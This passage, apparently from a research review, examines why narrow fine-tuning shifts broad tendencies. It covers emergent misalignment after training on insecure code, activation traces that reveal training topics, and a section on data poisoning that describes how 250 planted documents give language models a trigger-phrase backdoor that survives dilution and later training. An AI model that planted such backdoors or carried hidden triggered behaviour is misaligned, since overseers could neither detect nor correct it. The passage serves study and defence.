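The line is less reliable for a model that wasn't used to fit it, explaining a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice, compared with 94% for flattery. Mukherjee and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could learn new facts if only its last layers were trained. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, training only the attention layers preserved old facts but taught the model almost no new ones, so a method that limits side effects may also limit learning.

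### Why a tendency may be easier to teach than facts

A simple calculation suggests why a small dataset might shift a tendency more easily than it stores separate facts. Split the gradient from each training example into two parts,

gᵢ = c + eᵢ,

where c is the same for every example and eᵢ is particular to one. If the weights have barely moved, M examples together push the model along

Σᵢ gᵢ = M c + Σᵢ eᵢ.

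The shared parts add up in full. If the particular parts point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and their combined length grows only with the square root of M. Suppose each particular part has length 1 and each shared part only 0.1. After 6,000 examples, the shared parts have a combined length of 600 and the particular parts about 77, while each separate fact has received a push of about 1. Palit and colleagues found a common shift of this kind when all the new facts had answers of a similar type.

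Changing a tendency may also take less new information than teaching facts. A model has to learn a separate answer for each of 6,000 arbitrary facts, but if it already knows a persona from pretraining, fine-tuning only has to make that persona more probable. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi similarly found that models learn real facts much faster when they already have some trace of those facts.

This explanation is still a hypothesis, though parts of it have support. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activity in similar directions on training prompts and unrelated ones, with moderate to high overlap.

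*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* includes a more direct test. Julian Minder and colleagues ran a fine-tuned model but reset its internal activity to pre-fine-tuning values along one direction, the average shift that fine-tuning had caused on random web text. This made the model worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, so the shift had been helping with those predictions. In two of three models, removing the shift also improved predictions on ordinary text. Fine-tuning had apparently made the model more likely to predict the training topic in any text, because doing so reduced the loss on every training document.

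The traces were strong enough to reveal what a model had trained on. The researchers gave an AI agent the activity differences from 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, but not the training data. It identified the general topic or purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace, and mixing ordinary text into the narrow training data weakened the traces. Both results would be expected if the traces come from content that all the examples share.

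Other results are harder to reconcile with the simple calculation. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared after the models had mostly learned to write insecure code, but it should appear early if the broad tendency is the easiest thing to learn. Writing insecure code may itself be a shared tendency that takes longer to spread to other subjects. Clarke and colleagues' 600 outdated bird names also all pushed the model in the same direction, yet they had little effect until the researchers added contrasting examples. A shared direction may therefore help a tendency form but not be enough to make it appear in unrelated answers.

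A proper test would train one model on examples that share a tendency and another on the same number of unrelated facts, with answers equally long and equally probable before training. None of these studies does this, though *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* comes closest by comparing stated beliefs with implanted facts. The political conversations also affected a test of gender bias, but synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy or unnecessary medical diagnoses changed the model's attitude only when the question was directly about the subject. They did not change its behaviour on other tasks.

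The researchers conclude that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than implanted facts do. However, the two datasets differed in both subject and format, which confounds the comparison. A political opinion also implies a position on many other questions, while a fact about factory farming leaves open what one should do about it. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted facts affected tasks such as writing code for an oven, but the right answer in those tasks depended directly on the fact.

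### A fixed number of documents

Data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful documents in a model's training data, can also change general behaviour with few examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. They report that 250 documents were enough for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but that the attack failed with 100.

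The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the planted documents made up a much smaller share of its data, 0.00016% of the tokens. Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution. But the researchers found the same pattern when they halved or doubled the training data for the two smaller sizes. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, the number of planted examples again mattered more than their share.

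This seems to conflict with the *Hubble* experiments, in which models memorised a text less well when the same number of copies was spread through a larger corpus. It also seems to need far fewer repetitions than the roughly 13,000 appearances per passage in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment, although that number was probably far more than necessary.

Part of the explanation may be that a trained reflex is much simpler to learn than a set of facts. All 250 documents teach the same link between one cue and one kind of response, and because any gibberish will do, the model doesn't have to store a particular answer. The cue is also identical in training and testing, so the test is closer to word-for-word completion than to answering a reworded question. In related experiments, Souly and colleagues found that similar phrases usually did not set off the trained behaviour. That precision suits a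 reflex, but a model that gave a product's temperature limit only after one exact phrase would be useless to most customers.

The cue probably also helps the reflex survive dilution. If the cue is rare in ordinary text, its internal representation may overlap little with those of other text, so later updates would seldom disturb it. Souly and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they trained models to switch from English to German after a cue, then continued training on ordinary text for at least 1,700 steps. The reflex slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had originally mixed the planted examples into the data.
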